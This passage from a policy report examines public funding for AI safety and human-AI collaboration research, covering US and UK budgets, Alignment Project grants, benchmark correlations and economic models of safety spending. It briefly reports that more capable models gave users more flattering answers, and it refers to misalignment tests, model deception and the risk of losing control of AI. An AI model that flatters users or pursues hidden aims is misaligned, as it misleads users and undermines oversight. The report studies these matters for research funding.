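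The agents could cost more than the participants. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent services a day at list prices. At that rate, giving each of the 408 participants one day of use would add about $980,000, bringing the total to nearly $1.5 million before grading. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many participants, which would raise the cost further.

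The funder should plan to repeat the experiment when a new generation of agents appears. The scores will probably change, but the ranking of the methods might not. If practice with feedback beat usual practice for two successive generations of agents, that would be good evidence that this research stays useful as AI improves. If neither method beat usual practice in a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, the funder would have good reason to stop funding work on those methods.

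## What governments pay for, and whether the money can be spent well

A $1.5 million trial of how people work with AI agents would cost less than a thousandth of the $2.8 billion that the US administration requested for AI research in fiscal 2026. Governments can afford such experiments, but they seldom list spending on them or on AI safety separately in their budgets, so it is hard to find out how much they already spend on either.

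### What the American budget tables can show

The National Science and Technology Council divides federal computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI. The $2.8 billion consists of $1,834.0 million that the administration requested for that category and $988.8 million that it requested for AI-related work in the other 11. Human-AI collaboration and the security and resilience of AI systems are two of the six focus areas within the AI category, but the council gives no amount for any of the six, and readers can't work out either one's share from its tables.

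Some related research is in other categories, for which the council does report how much involves AI:

| Category | Relevant research in it | AI-related, 2025 estimate | AI-related, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human-AI collaboration, security and resilience, and four other areas | $2,357.4m | $1,834.0m |
| Human interaction with computers | Decision-support systems, alongside exoskeletons and virtual reality | $254.7m | $97.1m |
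| Cybersecurity and privacy | Secure and resilient AI, alongside ordinary network security | $199.9m | $65.6m |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | Safe teamwork between people and robots | $48.5m | $26.3m |
| Networked physical systems | Dependable autonomous machinery | $62.9m | $13.1m |

The $97.1 million includes some spending on other things and leaves out whatever agencies report under AI, so it is not the budget for human-AI collaboration research.

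The National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for $576.3 million of the $988.8 million. It counts the same shares of its research as AI-related in 2024, 2025 and 2026: 37.7% for human interaction with computers, 40.3% for data management and 34.7% for software quality. A count of individual projects would hardly give the same percentages three years in a row, so NIH probably applies fixed ratios. If so, about a fifth of the $2.8 billion total depends on an assumption about how much of NIH's computing research involves AI.

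The administration called AI a priority, but its request for AI research was a third lower than the 2025 estimate of $4.2 billion. Its request for computing research as a whole was also a third lower, so AI's share stayed at 36%. Electronics was the only one of the 12 categories to grow.

Actual spending in fiscal 2026 is probably well above the $2.8 billion requested. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, and that its figures may not match final spending. It published the figures in May 2026, four months after Congress had rejected many of the proposed cuts. For example, the request includes about $517 million for AI at NSF, an amount based on a deep cut to NSF's budget that Congress rejected.

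Spending would remain far below the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's target of $32 billion a year for non-defence research after any plausible correction. Without the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the request is about $2.2 billion, or 7% of the target. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves about $3.3 billion, which matches the CSIS figure for that year.

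The administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for fiscal 2027, from $8.75 billion to about $3.96 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. NSF would spend $655.2 million of that on AI, less than in 2025. NSF has run a grant programme on AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but the committee's figures do not separate it from other AI research, so they don't show whether the programme would survive the cut.

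NSF expects the cut to lower its success rate for competitive awards from 18% to 7%. In 2021 its director told Congress that NSF was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. If that is still true, about 36% of proposals deserve support, and after the cut NSF would fund fewer than a fifth of them.

Congress may well refuse again. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version of the science bill on 12 November 2026, according to Akin. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the whole bill, up from $78 billion the year before. That total leaves room to spare NSF, though the committee also wants much more money for the 2030 census.

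### The small sum for testing AI

The clearest American spending on assurance is at NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that Congress attached to the fiscal 2026 bill. The statement confirms the ceiling of $10 million for CAISI but sets a minimum ("no less than") of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science. Congress also told agencies to follow the statement's directions, so the $55 million is an example of a protected share. House members (2026) who wrote to appropriators in April nevertheless described the $10 million ceiling as money "allocated to" CAISI.

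NIST seems to be spending about as much on CAISI as the ceiling allows. The House Science Committee reports that the administration's fiscal 2027 request would add $16.05 million to CAISI's budget, bringing it to $27 million, which implies a current budget of about $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". That aim is different from safety, and the request does not show how CAISI would divide the $5 million between the two.

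Proposed US funding favours safety more than the wording of recent strategy documents does. The administration's budget request would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's total by 54%, although about two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. The request would also take $28 million from NIST's quantum work and $19 million from its biotechnology work. But it dates from April 2026, three months before the White House left interpretability out of its research priorities, so the next request may be less generous. House appropriators would give NIST about $1.3 billion, well above the requested $854 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2026).

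CAISI would still be small. A 2025 law gave the Department of Energy $150 million to clean and organise scientific data for AI systems, which is 15 times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. The government does not necessarily spend 15 times as much on capability as on safety, because other agencies also fund safety research. But most safety research has no line of its own in a law, and the data work does, which shows that Congress can fund a specific kind of AI work quickly when it wants to.

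### What Britain announced in October 2026

The British government published a more detailed list. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the following items:

| Item | Amount | What it is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Defence: £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
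| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | AI's own safety and security: testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Defence: AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Defence: AI agents that protect computer networks, with a £25m fund for companies |
| R&D Procurement Scheme | £60m extra | Mixed: health and care, and AI security, assurance and safe adoption |
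| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m extra | Industry: investment in British AI companies |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Adoption: councils, small businesses and workers' skills |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m extra over three years | Research on productivity, jobs and living standards |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Industry: chip-design skills |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | Adoption: useful products, starting with health |
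| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence, Manchester | No amount given | Training for government specialists |

The amounts add up to £621 million. That total excludes the £10 million a year that HM Treasury also promises for work on how AI will change jobs, because this money may overlap with the AI Economics Institute's funding.

The first four items come under the heading "AI Security" and total £415 million, but only the £120 million is mainly for research on AI systems. The other £295 million is for protecting people from attacks and disease. A laboratory that detects outbreaks sooner is useful whether the pathogen was designed by a terrorist using AI or came from a farm, but it doesn't make AI systems safer.

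There is a good case for paying for both. Better network defences help even against foreign models whose developers ignore British safety research. But counting all £415 million as AI safety research would overstate spending on that research more than threefold. About a fifth of the package goes to making AI itself safe, or at most 29% if the whole procurement scheme is included. These figures are not shares of a research budget, because the package also pays for services for councils and investments in companies.

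HM Treasury does not give a period for the £120 million. Even spread over five years, the money would add £24 million a year to the institute's existing budget, more than twice CAISI's ceiling.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute to the package by giving the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. The companies set the prices of their models, so the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. The government will also depend on two developers whose models its institute tests.

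None of the items is specifically for human-AI collaboration research, even though HM Treasury's main example of AI's benefits involves such collaboration. AI helps NHS clinicians analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month. The number of suspected lung cancers they identify within 24 hours has risen by 11.5%, and the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 days to 5.6. These figures measure speed, but not whether clinicians miss fewer cancers with AI than without it, or how often they accept a wrong reading from the AI. A study of those questions would cost little compared with the package, and the procurement scheme's money for "safe adoption" could reasonably pay for it.

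### Joint funds and the gap between policy and practice

A smaller government can contribute to another country's programme instead of starting its own. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute are among the contributors to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs. This is close to the joint fund needed to address the free-rider problem between countries. A joint fund also spares each country from recruiting its own reviewers in a field with few specialists.

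Comparisons across many countries mostly cover policy, not research money. For a press release headed *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance compared 135 countries with the help of 135 regional experts. They looked at five areas:

- AI use in public services
- ethics and sustainability
- inclusion and diversity
- labour and skills
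- trust and safety

The average score was about 35 out of 100. Where a country had an active framework, such as a law or strategy, the experts found evidence that the government was carrying it out in 55% of cases overall and 45% of cases in the Global South. Public services scored lowest of the five areas.

The 55% figure is a reason for caution about strategies in general, since it suggests that governments often announce a policy and leave little evidence of acting on it. But the index is weak evidence about research, because it measures how well governments protect human rights, and a country could score highly without funding any safety projects. The experts also relied on what they could find, so a government that acts but publishes little may look inactive, which could explain part of the lower figure for the Global South. The data end in September 2025, before any of the budget decisions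 described above for fiscal 2026 and 2027.

### Eight hundred applications for sixty grants

The Alignment Project offers some evidence on whether safety funding can be spent well. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities also contributed. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's page for *The Alignment Project*. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

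The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. It then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 of those proposals for grants, about one in 13 of the original applications.

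The two stages spared roughly 700 applicants the work of writing a full proposal. The help for the remaining 101 may also have improved their projects, and was probably most useful to people new to alignment research. Such help might lead applicants to adjust their ideas to suit the institute's staff, but using outside reviewers for the final decision reduces that risk.

The 7.5% success rate is close to the 7% that NSF expects if Congress accepts the proposed cut. A low rate shows strong demand, but not that the rejected projects were good. The shortlist is a better guide to how much more the institute could have spent well. Funding all 101 shortlisted projects at the average amount would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the institute had. The institute may have shortlisted fewer projects because its budget was limited, so the extra amount it could have spent well could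 be higher than £18 million.

Spending £120 million on grants of average size would take about 267 projects, more than two and a half times the shortlist. Putting a third of the American AI request into safety would take about 1,300 projects, far more than the number of applications the Alignment Project received worldwide. Safety research is a wider field than alignment, and larger budgets would attract more people to it over time, but the comparison is a reason to raise the amount over several years.

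Three of the funded projects show how varied the work is.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe from the start. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Another component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. The grant funds safety by design, which the leading companies had neglected, according to the IAPS mapping.

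Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using a grant to apply the economics of incentives to AI. They are modelling what happens as a system adapts to its user's preferences over time. They also study what a system should remember and forget, which designers can choose for machines but not for people. The grant brings established economists into a field that is short of researchers.

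Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a standard optimiser will reach. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and influence. They will test it on larger models and study whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions.

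The institute has announced no results from the projects, which is unsurprising for a fund that opened in July 2025. The bigger concern is whether the funding will continue. The institute first promised another round for the summer, but by August 2026 it had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. HM Treasury has since announced the extra £120 million, which it says is for testing, research and standards, without mentioning grants. Researchers who moved into alignment for these projects have no assurance that they can stay in the field.

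### People, computing power and working institutions

Safety programmes need specialists both to do the research and to choose and supervise it. The AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a government can compete for experts, at least when it offers priority access to the best models and freedom to work like a start-up. The administration's requested increase for NIST's AI work would pay for 34 new positions. But when these bodies hire from universities, they may take people who would otherwise have applied for grants.

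Computing power is also expensive. The AI Security Institute lists it among the barriers that have held back alignment research, and the Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing and credits for commercial models. In the United States, Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, according to Federal Budget IQ. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. At that rate, $30 million would cover 50 researchers for a year of 250 working days. The pilot also serves teams that need much less, but public resources are small for a university group that wants to study how people work with agents at the scale companies use them.

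An agency can also be poorly prepared to spend the money it receives. In April 2026 the president dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which approves NSF's major awards and oversees its policy. Every seat was still empty in early July, according to the House Science Committee. An executive order of August 2025 also requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, so a project that scientists have approved can still be rejected. NSF would have enough administrators under the 2027 request, which would raise its budget for staff and operations by 1.3%. But it would spend about 11 cents on administration for every dollar of research and education money, up from about four.

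The president's science office would have 33 staff positions and a budget of $8 million to cover all of science and technology. It would be a substantial task for an office of that size to write a national AI research plan that assigned funding to safety and collaboration, and to check each year that agencies had kept to it.

### Old projects with new labels

When safety is in favour, agencies and governments have a reason to rename their work, as applicants do. An agency can move a programme to a different heading in its annual report, and a government can present an existing commitment as part of a new package.

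The Stanford project shows why a funder can struggle to recognise a renamed project. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the optimiser, and part of the new work will examine whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, which are aims of capability research. The project counts as safety research because the team will also test whether predictable training gives people practical control over what a model learns, which an ordinary optimisation project might never do. If the team reported only faster training, the safety grant would have paid for capability research.

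A funder could apply the same reasoning to every proposal by asking which measurement the team would drop if the money came from a general AI programme. If the team would drop none, it has probably only relabelled a general AI project. A team studying human-AI collaboration might name a count of how often users accept wrong advice, and a team working on AI security might name a test in which outsiders try to break the system.

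The AI Security Institute takes a different approach with its smaller Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition, but every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it, and a funder cannot observe what would have happened without the grant.

Relabelling an existing project as safety research can be useful, because the project may be exactly what a safety programme needs and its team is ready to start. It does harm when officials take the renamed projects as evidence that they have filled a gap, and stop looking for people to work on it.

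### How to find out what a grant changed

Governments mostly report what they spend and whom they fund. The National Science and Technology Council calls the 2026 request a "performance-driven strategy designed to maximize outcomes", but its tables contain only budgets. The AI Security Institute has disclosed more than many funders do by publishing its grant winners and how it chose them, but this information does not show what the grants achieved.

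The Alignment Project could begin to estimate how much research its money added by tracking the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected. Suppose all 60 funded projects go ahead, and about half of the 41 also go ahead with money from elsewhere. If the funded projects would have found other money at the same rate, about 30 of them would have happened anyway. The £27 million would then have produced 30 extra projects at £900,000 each, not 60 at £450,000. The true cost per extra project would probably be higher still, because reviewers preferred the 60 and other funders probably would have too.

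A lottery would give a fairer comparison. Reviewers often cannot say which of several middling proposals is best. If a funder had paid for the best proposals as usual and had money left for 20 of the next 40, which scored about equally, it could choose the 20 by lot. Any later difference between the winners and losers would then be due to the grant or to chance. If 18 of the winners' projects went ahead and only 10 of the losers', chance would be an unlikely explanation. A result of 18 against 14 could plausibly be due to chance, so the funder would have to combine several rounds.

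A funder needs to know whether a project went ahead, whether anyone used the results, and whether they made a system safer. Citations are a poor measure of success, since a widely cited method may fail on the next generation of models. An AI security institute can judge success better than most funders because it already tests advanced models. It could try each funded method on a new model and publish the results, including the failures.

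Such checks can also come too early. Within a year or two, a funder can count the projects that went ahead, but a basic idea may take much longer to prove useful, as reinforcement learning did. If a programme had to show safer systems within three years, its managers would choose projects with quick, measurable results. They would fund fixes to familiar failures, which automated researchers can now produce cheaply, and reject the less certain work that companies are least likely to pay for.

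## Whether safety and capability research compete, and how to set the shares

A share of the research budget reserved for safety is hard to enforce when some research makes a system both safer and more capable. It also takes money from other uses, and how much is lost depends largely on what companies already fund.

Training on human feedback is the best-known example of research that served both safety and capability. People compare two of a model's answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first so that its answers score higher. The first model learns to give the kinds of answers people prefer, which can include both refusals to help a burglar and clear, correct answers that make it more useful. Nobody can cleanly divide the cost of developing the technique between safety and capability research.

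### Which safety tests also measure capability

"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how easily the field's own benchmarks, or standard tests, allow this.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. To do this, they converted the models' results on 12 general tests, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, to a common scale. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

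Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability measures little new. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

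| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answers hard science questions (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 78% |
| Gives answers that users or graders prefer (two tests) | 62% and 79% |
| Copes with altered or deliberately tricky text (three older tests) | 46% to 82% |
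| States its confidence accurately | 20% |
| Shows little social bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability, so a team could improve its score on one of these by training a bigger model, without any new idea about safety. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks. They gave users more flattering answers and contained more information that could help an attacker. The case for separate funding is strongest for these problems, because ordinary progress seems to make them worse.

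How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the subject being tested. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 85% confidence is off by ten points, yet it has a better score of 0.06 because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

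The study left out transparency research, which includes much of interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks, so it cannot show whether the safety subject that US officials have named most often is separable from capability. Nor can a correlation across models establish its cause, since the developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. A safety property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A triage tool that knows more medicine will probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a safety budget need not pay for that improvement if developers will make it anyway.

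Later tests mostly support the view that some safety properties are distinct from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that such figures can change as new models appear. The correlation between capability and results on misalignment tests was −0.45 among its first 21 models and −0.16 across 40, although the margin of error was wide enough that the difference could be chance. More capable models in this study tended to resist attacks on their safeguards better (a correlation of 0.34), the opposite of what Ren and colleagues had found two years earlier with other tests.

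Safety also consists of several distinct properties. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and compared the benchmarks that had passed their check. Apart from the three tests of resistance to attack, many of these had very low correlations with each other. A model that resists attack may still flatter its user, so an average safety score would be a poor measure of either trait.

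The definition of a safe answer is changing too. Benchmarks have usually counted refusals as safe, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a move towards rewarding helpful answers, such as an explanation of why the model cannot comply. This is probably better for users, but it also gives more capable models an advantage because they explain things better.

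### What this means for a call for proposals

An agency should name the property it wants to change, such as flattery or resistance to attack, and ask each team to show a gain beyond what greater capability alone would bring. Suppose a team's method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 72 and its capability score from 50 to 58. If models without the method usually score 70 for safety when their capability score is 58, the method accounts for only two of the 12 points gained.

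The simplest way to make this comparison is to apply the method to a fixed model and test its safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular, so an agency should write the comparison into the grant's terms. It could also ask for results on models of several sizes, because if the problem shrinks steadily as models grow, the agency could spend the money better elsewhere.

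This check would not work for projects that look for unknown kinds of failure, because they have no benchmark yet. Requiring one would exclude the work that companies are least likely to do. For these proposals, the agency would have to rely on reviewers' judgement and require the team to produce a test as one of its results.

### How a funder with 50 should divide it

Even projects that are easy to tell apart compete for money, researchers and computing power. In an example with invented numbers, a funder has 50 to spend and puts a weight of 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on safety. Companies already spend 900 on capability and 30 on safety.

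Returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of spending in an area adds the same amount of progress. The value of one more unit of spending is then the area's weight divided by what everyone already spends on it.

If public and private capability research are substitutes, the government's first unit of spending on capability is worth 0.9/900, or 0.001. Its first unit on safety is worth 0.1/30, or 0.0033. Even after the government has spent its whole budget of 50 on safety, another unit there would be worth 0.1/80, or 0.00125, which is still more than 0.001. The whole budget should therefore go to safety, even though the government cares nine times as much about capability.

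Now suppose that public basic research is a different good from company research, and that only 100 goes to it. The funder's weight of 0.9 then applies to basic research. Even after the funder spends all 50 on it, another unit of basic research would be worth 0.9/150, or 0.006. That is more than the 0.0033 from the first unit of safety research, so the whole budget should go to capability.

The funder's values are the same in both cases. The table shows how much of the 50 should go to safety with other weights.

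| Weight on safety | Public and private capability research are substitutes | Public basic research is a different good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

If the weight on safety is between about 0.08 and 0.17, the best split of the budget depends on whether safety and capability research substitute for each other. Someone who cares about safety as much as capability would give safety the whole budget either way.

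Reality is probably somewhere in between. With the original weights, the funder should give everything to safety if at least 720 of existing capability spending is a close substitute for what the government would buy, and give safety nothing if 220 or less is. Between those figures it should split the money. Two officials who agree about the importance of safety could recommend opposite budgets because they disagree about how much company spending is a close substitute.

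The same question applies to private safety research. If only 5 of the companies' 30 goes to the subjects a public programme would study, such as how AI systems interact, the first public unit spent on them is worth 0.02. Safety should then get about 10 of the 50, even if public basic research is a different good. Companies might also respond to a public programme by cutting their own safety spending, which would make the programme worth less than in this example.

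In their July 2026 memorandum on US research priorities, Kratsios and Vought apply a version of the substitution test. Agencies that want to expand later-stage development significantly must justify why it would not happen without federal support. The memorandum does not ask for the same justification for foundational research, and it calls for that research to receive a larger share. In effect, Kratsios and Vought assume that foundational research would not happen without federal support, but that development might. Their assumption about foundational research is reasonable for the scientific datasets and models that, by their account, no single organisation can assemble. It is weaker for foundational research on language models, which large companies also do.

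### A model of how much society should spend

The example divides a fixed budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the total should be. His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and lowering the risk that AI kills everyone. Spending means consuming less now in return for a better chance of having a future. At the best level of spending,

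*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. With *η* at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income.

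The full calculation assumes that the 1% risk arrives after ten years, that half of it cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. It gives a spending level of 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. None of these figures includes any value for future generations.

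Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, over 100 times the administration's request for all AI research in fiscal 2026.

These percentages need caution because the equations in the March 2025 version appear to count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. Jones values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and, in his model, remove only two-thirds of that risk. If all ten years of cost are counted, his baseline assumptions justify no spending. A 5% risk over the same decade would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential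 risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a higher risk than his baseline or a more effective way to reduce it.

Nobody has good evidence on how much risk safety spending would remove, so Jones tries almost the whole range of assumptions, from no reduction in the removable risk to a 99% reduction if a year's GDP were spent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, avoid the question by asking what society would pay to eliminate the risk. Even for a 1% risk, their answer is at least 10% of consumption every year, partly because they assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. That is the most society should pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence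 would harm people and does not examine what incentives it would have.

Jones's model is less useful to a research agency than its subject suggests. Spending in the model includes anything that lowers the risk, and Jones mainly compares it with the output that countries gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, so slower deployment could count as much as grants. The model also treats income as fixed, so it has no capability budget for safety to compete with. Because it has only one decision-maker, it does not distinguish public from private money.

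### A model of how a company should divide its computing power

Gan does put safety and capability in competition. In his model a frontier developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. At any moment, the danger of losing control of AI is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from systems at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger in each further step, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves every later hazard. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure at each level.

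At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. A regulator then tries to lower the risk without reducing the value of customers' services by more than 11.5% over the period or delaying any milestone by more than a year.

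Raising safety's share of computing to 14.8% by taking it from customers reduces the risk to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early reduces the risk further, to 51%, while taking the same amount from customers. Under this plan, safety starts with more than a third of the computing and falls back to 5% by the halfway point. Early research helps more because its findings reduce all the danger that follows.

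Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing depends on what happens when the rapid progress ends. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all computing, they would lose a lot from delay, so taking the computing from them now does less harm. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of all computing, because a cut then causes less delay. The assumed chance of catastrophe does not affect the answer. If it starts at 25% instead of 75%, the best early plan reduces it to 14%, and the threshold is still 63.5%.

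In Gan's model, finding out whether safety research can be separated from capability research is worth more than finding out how productive it is. Gan tried 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and compared a fixed rule with a rule chosen with full knowledge. In the ten cases where safety work did not also advance capability, the fixed rule added at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. In the other three, it added up to 5.9 points with the main budget, even if customers could use all the computing that became free. Safety work that speeds up progress takes less away from customers, so a regulator that knew this could have required more of it.

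Much of the model does not apply to a national budget. A developer can move chips from one use to another, including away from serving customers, but an agency has no customers to take computing from and mostly pays people, who take years to train. Cutting capability research also slows a developer's own progress, which gives it more time for safety, whereas a government that cuts capability grants hardly slows the companies, so it loses the research without gaining time.

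The argument for spending early carries over better, because knowledge that reduces later danger is worth more if it arrives sooner. But it conflicts with the practical case for raising a safety budget gradually while the field trains people. The agency can act on both arguments by quickly funding what it can buy immediately, such as computing power and tests, and expanding grants as good applicants appear.

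### Four rules for a strategy

A fixed share hedges against not knowing whether public and private research are substitutes. The funder with 50 can compare each split with the best split in each case. The losses below are in thousandths of a point on the funder's own scale of value.

| Amount for safety | Loss if substitutes | Loss if different goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 33 |
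| 25 | 13 | 103 |
| 50 | 0 | 267 |

Giving safety 10 of the 50 is never the best choice, but it keeps the worst loss close to its minimum. This one-fifth share is not a recommendation, because it comes from invented numbers, and the proposed one-third share was not based on a calculation. But the example shows why a moderate share can be sensible for a funder who cannot establish the facts. The agency should revisit the share when it learns more about what companies fund.

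If safety's share of research funding rose with measured capability, it would respond to growing danger without a new political decision each year. A strategy might start at 10% and add two points each time a capability index doubled, up to 30%. The index would be the weak point, because it is hard to keep both stable and informative. Ren and colleagues' capability score compares models with each other, so its scale shifts when new models join the group. A fixed set of tests would avoid that, but it stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Agencies also plan their budgets more than a year ahead, so the extra money would arrive late.

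Gan's results instead support a safety share that starts high and falls. In his model, the share should rise only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. That could happen if today's methods turn out to suit only today's systems. A rising share is therefore more likely to be right for research that needs the newest models than for work on lasting problems such as measurement.

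Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research. Such a tax would raise more as companies invested more, without anyone having to measure capability. Legislators could still divert the revenue, and safety funding would fall if investment fell, even if the systems already in use were just as dangerous.

Conditions on all grants suit the safety properties that are hardest to separate from capability. If a triage tool's accuracy on rare cases improves as the tool gets better overall, a separate safety programme for that accuracy makes little sense, but the agency can require every team to report it. The agency could also require anyone who claims a safety gain to report the accompanying change in capability. Conditions avoid disputes over which projects count as safety research, but they apply only to publicly funded projects.

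A separate institute could collect the facts needed to apply the other rules. With access to many models, it could check each year which safety problems shrink as capability grows and which persist, and advise agencies to adjust their funding accordingly. It could also survey what companies fund, which would reduce the uncertainty about whether public research substitutes for company research or provides something different. An institute that did safety research should not be the only body that decides what counts as safety, because its budget would depend on the answer.

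Research on how people and AI work together fits differently into each rule:

| Rule | Place of human-AI collaboration research |
|---|---|
| Fixed share | Needs its own minimum, since a safety share defined by tests of models would leave out most studies of people |
| Rising share | Should follow how widely people use AI in important decisions, since a very capable model that nobody relies on needs little of this research |
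| Conditions on all grants | Any project that puts a tool in front of users tests the person alone, the system alone and the two together |
| Separate institute | Needs psychologists and partner workplaces such as hospitals, which a body set up to test models may not have |

An agency could separate collaboration research from capability research more easily than it could separate much of safety research, because it can measure collaboration by the gap between the score of a nurse using a tool and the score of the tool alone. A more capable model raises both scores, so a team could not widen the gap just by switching models unless the nurse also worked better with the new one.
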